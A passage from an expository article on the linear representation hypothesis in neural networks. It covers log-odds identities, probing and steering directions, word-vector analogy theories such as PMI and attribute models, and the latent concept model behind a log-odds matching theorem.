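# When neural networks encode concepts linearly: log-odds, independence and dependent concepts

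## What it means for a concept to be linearly encoded

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called vectors. One can picture a vector as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions, or low-dimensional subspaces, in these spaces. If it holds for gender, then adding the same vector changes the representation of a male version of a word or sentence into that of the female version, whether the subject is a monarch or a plumber. Researchers first saw this pattern in word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

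The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on much later. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers using it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of those papers take the hypothesis for granted and use it to justify tools that read or edit a network's internal vectors with simple linear algebra. How well it justifies them depends on what "linear" means, and researchers have meant several things by it. The differences are easiest to see at the output of a language model, where you can follow the arithmetic by hand.

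### From a context to a probability

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a context vector f(x) from the text so far, x. Its output layer holds a token vector g(y) for every possible next token y. Much of the research relies on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, which has 32,000 tokens and whose context and token vectors each have 4,096 entries.

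To score a candidate, the model takes the inner product of the two vectors: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For arrows of a given length, the score is highest when they point the same way. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total:

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Z(x)

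Here Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a toy model has two dimensions and four tokens, and the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" has the context vector (1, −0.5).

| Token | Token vector | Inner product | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.558 |
| queen | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.339 |
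| man | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 |
| woman | (0, 2) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.028 |

The awkward part of the formula is Z(x), because it depends on every token in the vocabulary. It drops out as soon as one compares two tokens. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and the logarithm undoes the exponential:

log( p(queen | x) / p(king | x) )
= ( f(x) · g(queen) − log Z(x) ) − ( f(x) · g(king) − log Z(x) )
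= f(x) · ( g(queen) − g(king) )

So the log-odds of two tokens equal the inner product of the context vector with the difference of their token vectors. In the table, the difference is (0, 1), its inner product with (1, −0.5) is −0.5, and the logarithm of 0.339/0.558 is also −0.5. The identity is exact and requires no assumption about language. Any fact about how the odds of two tokens vary across contexts is therefore also a fact about the geometry of their difference vector, which is why theorems about probabilities have consequences for directions.

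Adding the same vector to every token vector leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between token vectors have meaning. Because an exponential is never zero, a softmax model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, although many sequences never occur in real text, as Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) observe in *All or None*. When the data rule out a token completely, the model can only approach a probability of zero by pushing the log-odds towards infinity.

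### Concepts as differences between tokens

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation. For example, one can switch a sentence from English to French without changing its meaning, or change a man in it to a woman without changing its language. Formally, a concept is a latent (unobserved) variable. The context influences its value, which in turn influences the next token. In the simplest case, the concept has two values in a fixed order, such as male then female, so that the sign of a direction is meaningful.

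Two tokens that differ in exactly one concept form a counterfactual pair. "King" and "queen" are such a pair for gender, as are "man" and "woman", or the French "roi" and "reine". Subtracting the first token's vector from the second's gives the pair's difference vector. In practice, usable pairs are limited. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no token vector of its own, and Park and colleagues had 11 usable pairs for gender, compared with 63 for singular and plural nouns. Some concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, have no pairs at all, because "animal" has no opposite in the way that "male" does. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions beyond binary contrasts to cover such concepts.

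Difference vectors allow an exact definition of linear encoding. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) treat each token as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per concept, so a counterfactual pair is two strings that differ in a single digit. A concept is linearly encoded in the token vectors if there is one unit vector u such that every difference vector for that concept is a positive multiple of u. The multiple may vary between pairs, but it has to be positive because the step from "king" to "queen" should not point the same way as the step from "woman" to "man". The definition for context vectors is the same, but uses pairs of contexts that differ in one concept and a unit vector v, which may differ from u.

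The toy model meets this definition for gender. "Queen" minus "king" is (0, 1) and "woman" minus "man" is (0, 2), so both are positive multiples of (0, 1). But the model fails the better-known analogy test, which checks whether "king" minus "man" plus "woman" exactly equals "queen". The sum is (2, 2), while "queen" is at (2, 1). The test requires the two difference vectors to have the same length as well as the same direction, so that the four tokens form a parallelogram.

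By the log-odds identity, if the two difference vectors are equal, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man" are the same in every context. If the vectors are merely parallel, one log-odds is a fixed multiple of the other. In the toy model the factor is two. The context vector (1, −0.5) gives log-odds of −0.5 and −1, and the context vector (−1, 1) gives 1 and 2. Marconato and colleagues prove that two difference vectors are parallel if and only if the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional, with the same nonzero factor in every context. (They require parallelism only in the part of the space that affects the model's probabilities.) The proof doesn't depend on meaning, so the difference between two meaningless strings of characters could be parallel to the difference between two others if their log-odds happened to be proportional. When parallel differences match a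 human concept, the source is probably a regularity in the text that people write.

Linearly encoding several concepts at once can also make parallel differences equal. Suppose royalty has a direction as well as gender, so that "king" minus "man" is parallel to "queen" minus "woman". As long as the two directions differ, the four token vectors form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides are equal in length. In the toy model, the royalty differences are (2, 0) and (2, −1), which are not parallel, so the gender differences could have unequal lengths. Analogies built from a concept that has a direction can therefore fail, but only if another concept in the analogy lacks one.

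### Reading a concept and changing it

According to Park and colleagues, researchers have meant three things by linearity. The first is that all counterfactual pairs for a concept share a direction. The second, used in probing, is that a linear function of the context vector predicts the concept. The third, used in steering, is that adding a fixed vector to the context vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

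At the output layer, a shared direction guarantees a linear readout. Suppose the next token is either "king" or "queen". By the identity, the log-odds of "queen" are the inner product of f(x) with the pair's difference vector, and by the definition that vector is a positive multiple of u. The log-odds are therefore the same multiple of f(x) · u. The multiple depends on the pair, but u is the same for "man" and "woman", "roi" and "reine", or any other such pair. Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 with a direction for French against Spanish computed only from word pairs. Its inner product with context vectors from random Wikipedia passages was negative for French and positive for Spanish, as the theorem requires. The gender direction did not predict which language the same passages were in.

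Most researchers use the word "probe" differently. They label a set of contexts, then fit the weights and a threshold that best separate the labels. If French texts in the sample were mostly about men, a probe for gender could end up partly detecting French, whereas a direction computed from counterfactual pairs would not. Lee and colleagues therefore count linear separability, the existence of some flat boundary between the two classes, as a fourth sense in which a concept can be linearly encoded. It is a weaker condition than the others because any boundary that separates the classes is enough, even one unrelated to the difference vectors.

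To steer gender alone, the added vector must also leave the log-odds for royalty unchanged. In the toy model, moving "woman" to (0, 1) gives both gender and royalty a direction. Adding (0, 1) to the context vector then raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man" by 1, while the log-odds of "king" over "man" stay at 2. If the royal tokens are shifted in the female direction, with "king" at (2, 1) and "queen" at (2, 2), the gender differences are still (0, 1), but the royalty differences become (2, 1), so adding (0, 1) also makes royalty more likely. Adding (−1, 2) instead changes only gender, because its inner product is 2 with the gender difference and 0 with the royalty difference.

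Park and colleagues prove the general version of this for concepts that can vary independently. They define a concept's context-side direction as a vector that changes the concept in a context without shifting the odds of any other concept. For gender, it points from contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," to their female counterparts. Such a vector has a positive inner product with the concept's own token direction and a zero inner product with those of the other concepts, and adding it changes the odds of that concept alone. To illustrate this with a single prompt, they gave LLaMA-2 "Long live the", which it completed with "king", and added increasing amounts of a gender vector. At a strength of 0.1 the most probable next token was "Queen", from 0.2 upwards it was "queen", and at 0.4 "king" had left the top five. Across 15 prompts that all called for "king", the gender vector raised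 the odds of "queen" and did not change the odds of the capitalised "King" over "king".

The vector that reads a concept and the vector that changes it are thus not the same in general, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object to the common habit of treating them as the same. The two are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of equal length. In the leaning toy model, doubling the second entry of every context vector and halving the second entry of every token vector preserves all inner products between contexts and tokens, so the model makes the same predictions. But the vector to add to contexts changes from (−1, 2) to (−1, 4) and the gender difference from (0, 1) to (0, 0.5), which shrinks the angle between them from 27 to 14 degrees. Any such change of coordinates keeps parallel difference vectors parallel but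 can change angles, so a claim about angles needs to specify an inner product.

### How many concepts, and in which model

Some recent formulations describe a network's whole internal vector, not just the direction for a single concept. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state the hypothesis as the claim that this vector is the sum of one vector for each concept present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalizes this as f(x) = A z(x), where the columns of the matrix A are the concept vectors and z(x) lists how strongly each concept is present, with only a few entries above zero for any one input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the claim that the vector is such a sum from the further claim that a linear function can recover each concept from it. They find a quantitative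 gap in capacity between linear and non-linear readouts, but even with linear readouts, the number of concepts can be exponential in the number of neurons.

A plain sum of concepts loses their order, as Zhang and McCoy illustrate with sequences of digits. If the concepts are "2", "1" and "7", their sum is the same for 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1, yet small networks easily learn to reverse such sequences. Treating each combination of digit and position as a separate concept would fix the sum, but the list of concepts would be very long and would not explain how they relate to each other.

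Following Lewis Smith, Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis by how many of a network's concepts it covers. The strong version holds that every concept a network uses has a linear direction. One good counterexample is enough to refute it, and there are several, including the circle on which some language models place the days of the week. The weak version holds that some concepts have linear directions. Most papers rely on this version, usually without saying so, but Lee and colleagues consider it barely a hypothesis at all. If a concept turns out to have another shape, a defender can reply that it was not one of the "some". Support is also hard to accumulate, because a direction for gender in one model is no evidence of a direction for tense, or of one for gender in a later model.

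They conclude that a claim of linear encoding is testable only once it names a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. The details they cite show how much each of these can affect the result. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, got 75% of analogies right on one test and under 30% on a larger one. A small network that had learned to play the board game Othello seemed at first to have no linear encoding of the board, because probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Neel Nanda and colleagues changed only the definition of the concept, probing the same vectors for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99%.

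With those four things fixed, Lee and colleagues say a concept has a linear representation if some linear function of the layer's vectors, plus a constant, predicts the concept's labels on the dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. The network uses that representation if a specified edit to the vector produces the matching change in output. They are right to define use separately, because a probe can find information that the rest of the network ignores. But the result depends heavily on the tolerance. The probes for black and white pieces would have met a lenient one, so two studies with different tolerances can both follow the definition and still disagree about the same network.

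The choice of layer matters most for the theory, because the log-odds identity holds for the vector that goes straight into the softmax, and the proofs of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues cover only that vector. A vector at an earlier layer still has to pass through nonlinear layers, so a difference of token vectors no longer determines how a given direction affects the probabilities. Lee and colleagues partly extend the theory to earlier layers by showing that adding a multiple of a concept vector to any layer's vector raises their inner product by a predictable amount. But this is arithmetic about the inner product and doesn't show how the network's output responds. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure well before the last layer. In one study of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy, probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues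 list as an open problem why the middle layers should do better than the one layer for which there are theorems.

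## Probability ratios and parallel differences in word vectors

Researchers first asked why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" when studying systems much simpler than a language model. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) give each word one vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in, and learn it only from which words occur close together. Neither is trained to solve analogies. The main explanations use the same step as the log-odds identity, in which a logarithm turns a ratio of probabilities into a difference of vectors. They differ on why text would have the ratios that make analogies work, and why a few hundred dimensions are enough to preserve them.

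### From co-occurrence counts to vector differences

Word2vec slides a window of a few words over the text. In its most studied version, skip-gram with negative sampling, each word i has a word vector w(i) for when it is at the centre of the window and a neighbour vector c(i) for when it is near some other central word. For every pair that occurs in the text, the algorithm draws k random pairs, then adjusts the vectors to give real pairs high inner products and random pairs low ones. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that the optimum is

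w(i) · c(j) = log( p(i, j) / ( p(i) p(j) ) ) − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Subtracting the equation for "king" from the one for "queen" removes k and the overall frequency of the neighbour j:

c(j) · ( w(queen) − w(king) ) = log( p(j | queen) / p(j | king) )

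GloVe instead fits the inner product to the logarithm of the raw count, minus a learned constant for each word. The same subtraction then leaves one extra constant, which doesn't depend on j.

Suppose a language has only four words, all equally common. The table shows how often each pair occurs together, as a multiple of the rate expected by chance.

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
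| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Dividing the "queen" row by the "king" row gives 2/3, 3/2, 2/3 and 3/2, and dividing "woman" by "man" gives the same four numbers. Their logarithms are −0.41, 0.41, −0.41 and 0.41, so the two difference vectors have the same inner product with every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors span the space, the two difference vectors must be identical, and the four word vectors form a parallelogram. The logarithm is essential because subtracting the rows without it gives (−0.2, 0.2, −0.6, 0.6) for "queen" and "king" and (−0.6, 0.6, −0.2, 0.2) for "woman" and "man", which aren't parallel.

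GloVe's creators had conjectured that analogies correspond to equal probability ratios. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved this for word2vec, showing that two word pairs have equal difference vectors if and only if their probability ratios are equal for every word in the vocabulary. The condition is plausible for gender. A word like "food" should be about as common near "king" as near "queen", while "he" should be more common near "king" and "man", and "dress" should be more common near "queen" and "woman".

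But the proof requires the inner products to match PMI exactly, and vectors with a few hundred dimensions can't exactly reproduce a table with tens of thousands of rows. *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) fitted vectors to PMI directly, and they were still off by 17% on average. Scoring an analogy combines six inner products, and the margin between the best answer and the runner-up is typically smaller than the error. A full explanation has to show both why the ratios are equal and why analogies still work when the fit is this rough.

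### What the early proofs assume

Arora and colleagues explain why word vectors with few dimensions can approximate PMI, whereas Levy and Goldberg's argument works only if the number of dimensions is unrestricted. They model text as generated by a hidden topic vector that drifts slowly around a sphere. At each step, a word appears with a probability given by the same softmax as in a language model, with the topic vector in place of the context vector. They also assume that word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they point evenly in all directions. The softmax denominator is then almost the same for every topic, and averaging over topics gives a PMI of approximately w(i) · w(j) / d, where d is the number of dimensions.

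Isotropy also reduces the error. Each of the n vocabulary words gives one noisy equation for a difference vector with only d unknown entries. If the noise is not aligned with the main directions of the word vectors, solving all the equations together multiplies the relative error by about √(d/n). With 300 dimensions and the 68,430-word vocabulary, this factor is roughly 1/15.

For 1,000 random topic vectors, the denominator mostly stayed within 10% of its average, as the theory predicts. But Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that word2vec's vectors occupy a narrow cone, which is hard to reconcile with full isotropy. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, add that perfect symmetry would make all the nonzero eigenvalues of the PMI matrix equal, while in real text they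 vary widely. The noise argument needs only a weaker form of isotropy, so it may still hold despite these findings. A larger limitation is that it assumes the ratios are equal up to noise, so it can't explain why they are.

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, start from meaning instead. In their terms, a word paraphrases a set of words if it predicts the same neighbours as the whole set, as "king" might for "man" and "royal" together. They show that in the skip-gram model the probability of a neighbour j, given a set of m words, is proportional to

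p(j)^(1−m) × p(j | word 1) × … × p(j | word m)

Each conditional probability is the exponential of an inner product, up to a constant, so multiplying the probabilities adds the vectors. However, the first factor is constant only if all words are equally frequent. If they are, analogies follow. Suppose "man" paraphrases "woman" plus some relation R, and "king" paraphrases the unknown word plus the same R. Subtracting one equation from the other removes R and gives the unknown word's vector as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". In real text, though, a few words are extremely common and most are rare. Gittens and colleagues call the assumption of equal frequencies "not realistic", although they note that vector addition works better when the training data are adjusted to make frequencies more even.

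Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, need neither isotropy nor uniform frequencies. They write each word's PMI values as one long vector and derive an exact identity: the vector for "queen" equals that for "king" minus "man" plus "woman", plus several error terms. One of these, the paraphrase error, compares the neighbours found when "queen" and "man" occur together with those found when "king" and "woman" do:

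log( p(j | queen, man) / p(j | king, woman) )

The other error terms measure how much the words within each pair depend on each other, and can cancel if the two pairs have similar dependence. The identity holds for any four words, so using it to explain analogies requires showing that the errors are small for real ones. Allen and Hospedales also assume that compressing PMI vectors into word vectors roughly preserves sums. A least-squares fit preserves them exactly, but word2vec's compression is nonlinear.

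Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested the theory on 100 million characters of Wikipedia in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. The compression was arguably linear enough, with an average correlation of 0.64 between the predicted and actual word vectors, but the paraphrases did much worse. Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory needs, such as "king" with "woman", ever appeared together in a five-word window, yet vectors trained with that window solved analogies about as well as expected. Where the paraphrase error could be computed, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how well each one paraphrased a given pair. The pair that the analogy called for ranked, on average, between about 730,000th and 52 millionth, depending on the relation. Missing pairs alone don't refute Allen and Hospedales, who had assumed a corpus large enough for every relevant pair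 to occur. The poor ranks are harder to reconcile with the theory, and they leave little reason to think that paraphrase makes analogies work.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a condition on only the four words in the analogy. They define shifted mutual information as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), and show that under their assumptions the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as this quantity rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same length, so the shifted information must be the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", and the same for "king" and "man" as for "queen" and "woman". The four-word table meets both requirements. The four vectors must also lie in one plane. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, although the theorem states that they are both, because four points in a plane with equal opposite sides can also form a crossed,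 bow-tie shape.

The proof assumes an exact fit to PMI and makes two other strong assumptions: every word is equally likely to recur near itself, and neighbour vectors are a scaled copy of word vectors. The first of these two is a fair approximation, because a word's frequency and its rate of occurring near itself have a correlation of 0.83. The second looks wrong for word2vec, because Mimno and Thompson found that its word vectors lie in a cone pointing directly away from the neighbour vectors. In practice, the correlation between shifted information and squared distance was only about 0.5 in absolute value. The ratio theorem is more robust because it needs neither of the last two assumptions.

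### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive equal ratios from simpler assumptions, which none of these proofs does. They treat each word as a list of d binary attributes, such as royal or not royal and male or female, and at first suppose that all 2^d combinations exist as words. Their main assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, so the ratio of two words' co-occurrence rate to the rate expected by chance is a product with one factor per attribute. If an attribute's two values are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when the words have the same value and 1 − s when they differ, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1. If one value is more common, the factors change but the argument still holds.

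The four-word table is an instance of this model, with a strength of 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. "Man" and "woman" match in royalty but not gender, so their entry is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Replacing "king" with "queen" changes only the gender factor, by an amount that depends only on the neighbour's gender, and replacing "man" with "woman" changes it by the same amount. The ratios are equal because the attributes are independent.

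It also gives the table a regular form. Call the table M, and let G be the two-by-two table of gender factors, with 1.2 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. M consists of four copies of G, each multiplied by a royalty factor:

M = [ 1.5 G, 0.5 G ; 0.5 G, 1.5 G ]

This is a Kronecker product, so its eigenvectors are easy to find. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a Kronecker product are products of the eigenvectors of its parts, and its eigenvalues are products of the parts' eigenvalues. In the symmetric case, each eigenvalue is the number of words times the strengths of the attributes involved.

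| Eigenvector (man, woman, king, queen) | What it encodes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing: it is the same for every word | 4 |
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | royalty | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| (−1, 1, −1, 1) | gender | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | royalty times gender | 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 |

The K-dimensional word vectors whose inner products best approximate M use the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. With two dimensions, "king" and "queen" have the same vector. A third dimension separates them, with "man" at (1, −0.71, −0.45), "woman" at (1, −0.71, 0.45), "king" at (1, 0.71, −0.45) and "queen" at (1, 0.71, 0.45), so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" exactly. With a fourth dimension, the two are no longer equal. The sum has −0.95 in the new entry, while "queen" has 0.32, and the sum is closer to "king" than to "queen".

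In a larger vocabulary, the problem can start before the vectors include every attribute. Two attributes with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 have a product of 0.56, so their joint eigenvector ranks ahead of the eigenvector for an attribute with a strength of 0.1. Vectors built from M therefore give near-perfect analogies only if the strengths are small and similar and the vectors have few dimensions.

Taking the logarithm removes the problem because it turns the product of factors into a sum. In the example, each entry of log M is the sum of a constant, a term of ±0.55 whose sign depends on whether royalty matches, and a term of ±0.20 whose sign depends on whether gender matches. No term depends on both, so the fourth eigenvalue is zero. In general, log M has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and analogies hold exactly whatever the strengths. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia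 text, using the 19,544 questions of the first large analogy test. Vectors built from log M did better than those built from M, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added.

Training word2vec has almost the same result as calculating eigenvectors. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors and found that the resulting models behave very similarly to word2vec. They could then solve for the whole course of training from corpus statistics alone. The models learn perpendicular subspaces one at a time and finish with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix close to PMI. A model with few dimensions should therefore retain the strongest attributes.

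### Noise, missing words and deleted pairs

The attribute model also explains why analogies still work when the PMI table contains errors. If N is the number of words, the eigenvalues for attributes grow in proportion to N, while the largest eigenvalue of independent random noise grows only as √N. With 12 attributes, and therefore 4,096 words, an attribute as weak as gender in the example has an eigenvalue of about 830. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every entry, several times the size of the gender effect, has a largest eigenvalue of only about 128. Adding too many dimensions eventually brings in eigenvectors that consist of noise, and accuracy falls again. The argument doesn't cover errors that are correlated across words, which would not average out like this.

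Most combinations of attributes have no word in any real language. Korchinski and colleagues therefore kept a random 15% of the 4,096 words, which removes more than 97% of the table, and added noise. Analogies still worked well with at least 12 dimensions. An extension in which words can be neutral on an attribute, as "table" is on gender, changes the main structure only slightly. However, random deletion leaves the attributes uncorrelated. The gaps in a real vocabulary depend on meaning (royal words, for example, mostly refer to people), so this test is weaker than it seems from the 97% figure.

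The attribute model explains a surprising finding from 2020. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed the direct evidence for a relation from the training data, including every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and the analogies persisted. In the model, each word has exactly one partner that differs only in gender. Deleting those pairs empties 4 of the 16 entries in the small table, but only one in every 4,096 entries when there are 12 attributes. The gender direction depends on how "king" and "queen" co-occur with all the other words, and the deletion leaves those co-occurrences in place. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion with Wikipedia data, and accuracy barely fell.

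This result also helps choose between the theories. The condition on shifted information includes the probability of "king" and "queen" occurring together. After the deletion, that probability is zero, so its logarithm is undefined, yet the analogy still works. The ratio condition holds across the vocabulary except at the few deleted entries.

The model's weak point is that Korchinski and colleagues assume the attributes are independent without measuring whether they are. They note that the model also ignores that words such as "bank" have several senses and that some attributes are nested inside others. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses nested attributes, using the finding that average co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. When a continuous variable drives co-occurrence,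 as in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), the vectors can form a circle instead of a parallelogram.

### What the analogy tests measure

Lee and colleagues note that GloVe's score drops from about 75% to under 30% on BATS, a larger test that covers a broader mix of inflections, word formation, facts and lexical relations. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since they only describe what happens if the ratios are equal. It suggests that for many relations the ratios aren't close to equal, or that the vectors fit the ratios too poorly. So the theorems can't support a general claim that relations between words are directions.

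Analogy accuracy varies widely between relations. With word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, Ethayarajh and colleagues got 95.4% accuracy for the capitals of common countries and 9.2% for currencies. They attribute much of the difference to frequency. The capital pairs occurred together a median of about 3,400 times and the currency pairs 19 times, and the vectors fit rare pairs less precisely. But frequency can't explain all of it. Cities and their states occurred together more often than the capital pairs, at about 4,500 times, but reached only 74.4%, while comparatives such as "big" and "bigger" reached 87.2% with a median below 200. Deleting the pairs also did not destroy the analogies, as it should have if the rarity of the pair were decisive. The variation in shifted information within a relation predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of −0.70.

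The tests are also poor measures of parallelism. The standard test doesn't allow the words in the question as answers. In the four-dimensional example above, "king" was closer to the sum than "queen" was, but the test would exclude "king", "man" and "woman" and mark "queen" correct. According to Fournier and Dunbar, the usual score also depends on how close the words in a pair are to each other and whether the two sides of a relation occupy separate regions of the space. Parallelism contributes only a small part of the success. Using measures that isolate parallelism, Fournier and two co-authors found in 2020 that difference vectors for the same relation are more parallel than chance would predict, but still closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Much of each difference vector is therefore specific to its pair, and the exact parallelograms in these theories account only for the part that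 the pairs share.

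## How matching log-odds confine a concept to one direction

A language model predicts the next token from a whole context, so a theory of its token vectors has to describe contexts as well as words. Jiang and colleagues do this with a model in which contexts and tokens share one set of latent concepts. They prove a counterpart of the ratio theorem for word vectors. If the log-odds for a concept's two values are the same constant in every context that doesn't determine the concept's value, then all of the concept's difference vectors are parallel within a certain subspace. The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra and establishes a stronger result, that the vectors are equal. It also shows that the direction they share can reflect nothing about a concept except how common it is.

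### The latent concept model

The model has m concepts, each with the value 0 or 1. Each combination of values has its own token, so the token determines the value of every concept. For example, if the two concepts are royal and female, (1, 1) is a royal female, with the token "queen", and (0, 0) is a male commoner, with the token "man".

A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others unknown. Jiang and colleagues call a concept "core" to a context if it has the same value in every combination of concept values that could have produced the context. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open, so its type is (1, ◇), with ◇ for "unknown". Each of the m concepts can be 0, 1 or unknown in a context, so there are 3^m types of context for 2^m tokens.

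The model's main assumption is that a context affects the next token only through its core concepts:

p(c | x) = p(c | the values that x fixes)

All the probabilities in the table therefore follow from how often each combination occurs overall. Suppose 20% of tokens are royal, 40% are female, and the two concepts are independent. Then "king" has an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the other three overall probabilities are calculated the same way. Conditioning on what each context fixes gives the rest of the table.

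| Context | Royal, female | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw a" | ◇, ◇ | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| "The ruler of a kingdom is a" | 1, ◇ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "The peasant is a" | 0, ◇ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| "He is a" | ◇, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "She is a" | ◇, 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The remaining four types of context fix both concepts and give a single token a probability of 1.

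A language model has to reproduce these probabilities with a softmax over inner products between a context vector f(d) for each type of context d and a token vector g(c) for each combination c. Jiang and colleagues assume that training can set each vector freely, as if the model stored them in two lookup tables. Their argument uses no feature of the transformer, so they conclude that linear structure isn't specific to an architecture. But a real network computes all its context vectors with the same weights, so it may not be able to set each one independently.

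### What the simplifications exclude

The least realistic assumption is that every combination of concepts has its own token. LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is large enough for fourteen binary concepts, which need 16,384 tokens, but not for fifteen, which need 32,768. The 27 concepts that Jiang and colleagues use in their LLaMA-2 experiments would need 134 million, and they acknowledge that many combinations have no natural token. This affects the log-odds theorem little, because the proof applies to whichever counterfactual pairs exist.

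The assumption also rules out two combinations that share a token, such as the singular and plural of "sheep". In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) object that such many-to-one mappings are common in language, and that some concepts, such as a speaker's intent, may never show in the text. They replace the assumption with a measure of how well the text determines the concepts, but their results are then only approximate. Synonyms are also a problem for the original assumption, unless another concept distinguishes them.

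Under the assumption, every concept has counterfactual pairs, and each pair differs in exactly one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that real vocabularies lack pairs for some concepts and that one pair can correspond to several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" may differ in more than gender, because a queen can be a ruler or a ruler's wife.

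Restricting concepts to two values is less serious, but it makes a concept like language awkward to represent. Using a separate concept for each language ("is French", "is Spanish") would require the model to have a token for a word that is both French and Spanish. Liu and colleagues allow any finite number of values.

How the model treats contexts matters most for the theorem. It represents a context only by the concepts it fixes, so "The ruler of a kingdom is a" and "The person on the throne is a" must have the same context vector. A context also cannot partly fix a concept. "The nurse is a" makes "woman" more likely than "man" without excluding "man", so gender is not core to it. The model can represent this difference in likelihood only by making "nurse" a separate concept correlated with gender. Even one conceivable exception keeps a concept from being core, so few contexts in real text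 would settle gender.

### The theorem

When the concept is gender, c stands for the values of all the other concepts, and the difference vector Δ(c) is the token vector for the female version of c minus the token vector for the male version. If the only other concept is royalty, the two difference vectors are "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man".

The context vectors f(d) of all contexts that leave gender open have a span, S, which is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding them. The orthogonal projection Π onto S keeps the part of a vector that lies in S and removes the part perpendicular to S.

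Log-odds matching is the condition that, for every c and every context d that leaves gender open,

log( p̂(female c | d) / p̂(male c | d) ) = κ, where κ = log( P(female) / P(male) )

Here p̂ is the language model's probability and P is the overall probability in the data. Jiang and colleagues put the value 0 on top in both ratios, which only reverses the signs. They prove in Theorem 3 that under this condition the projected difference vectors ΠΔ(c) for all c are parallel.

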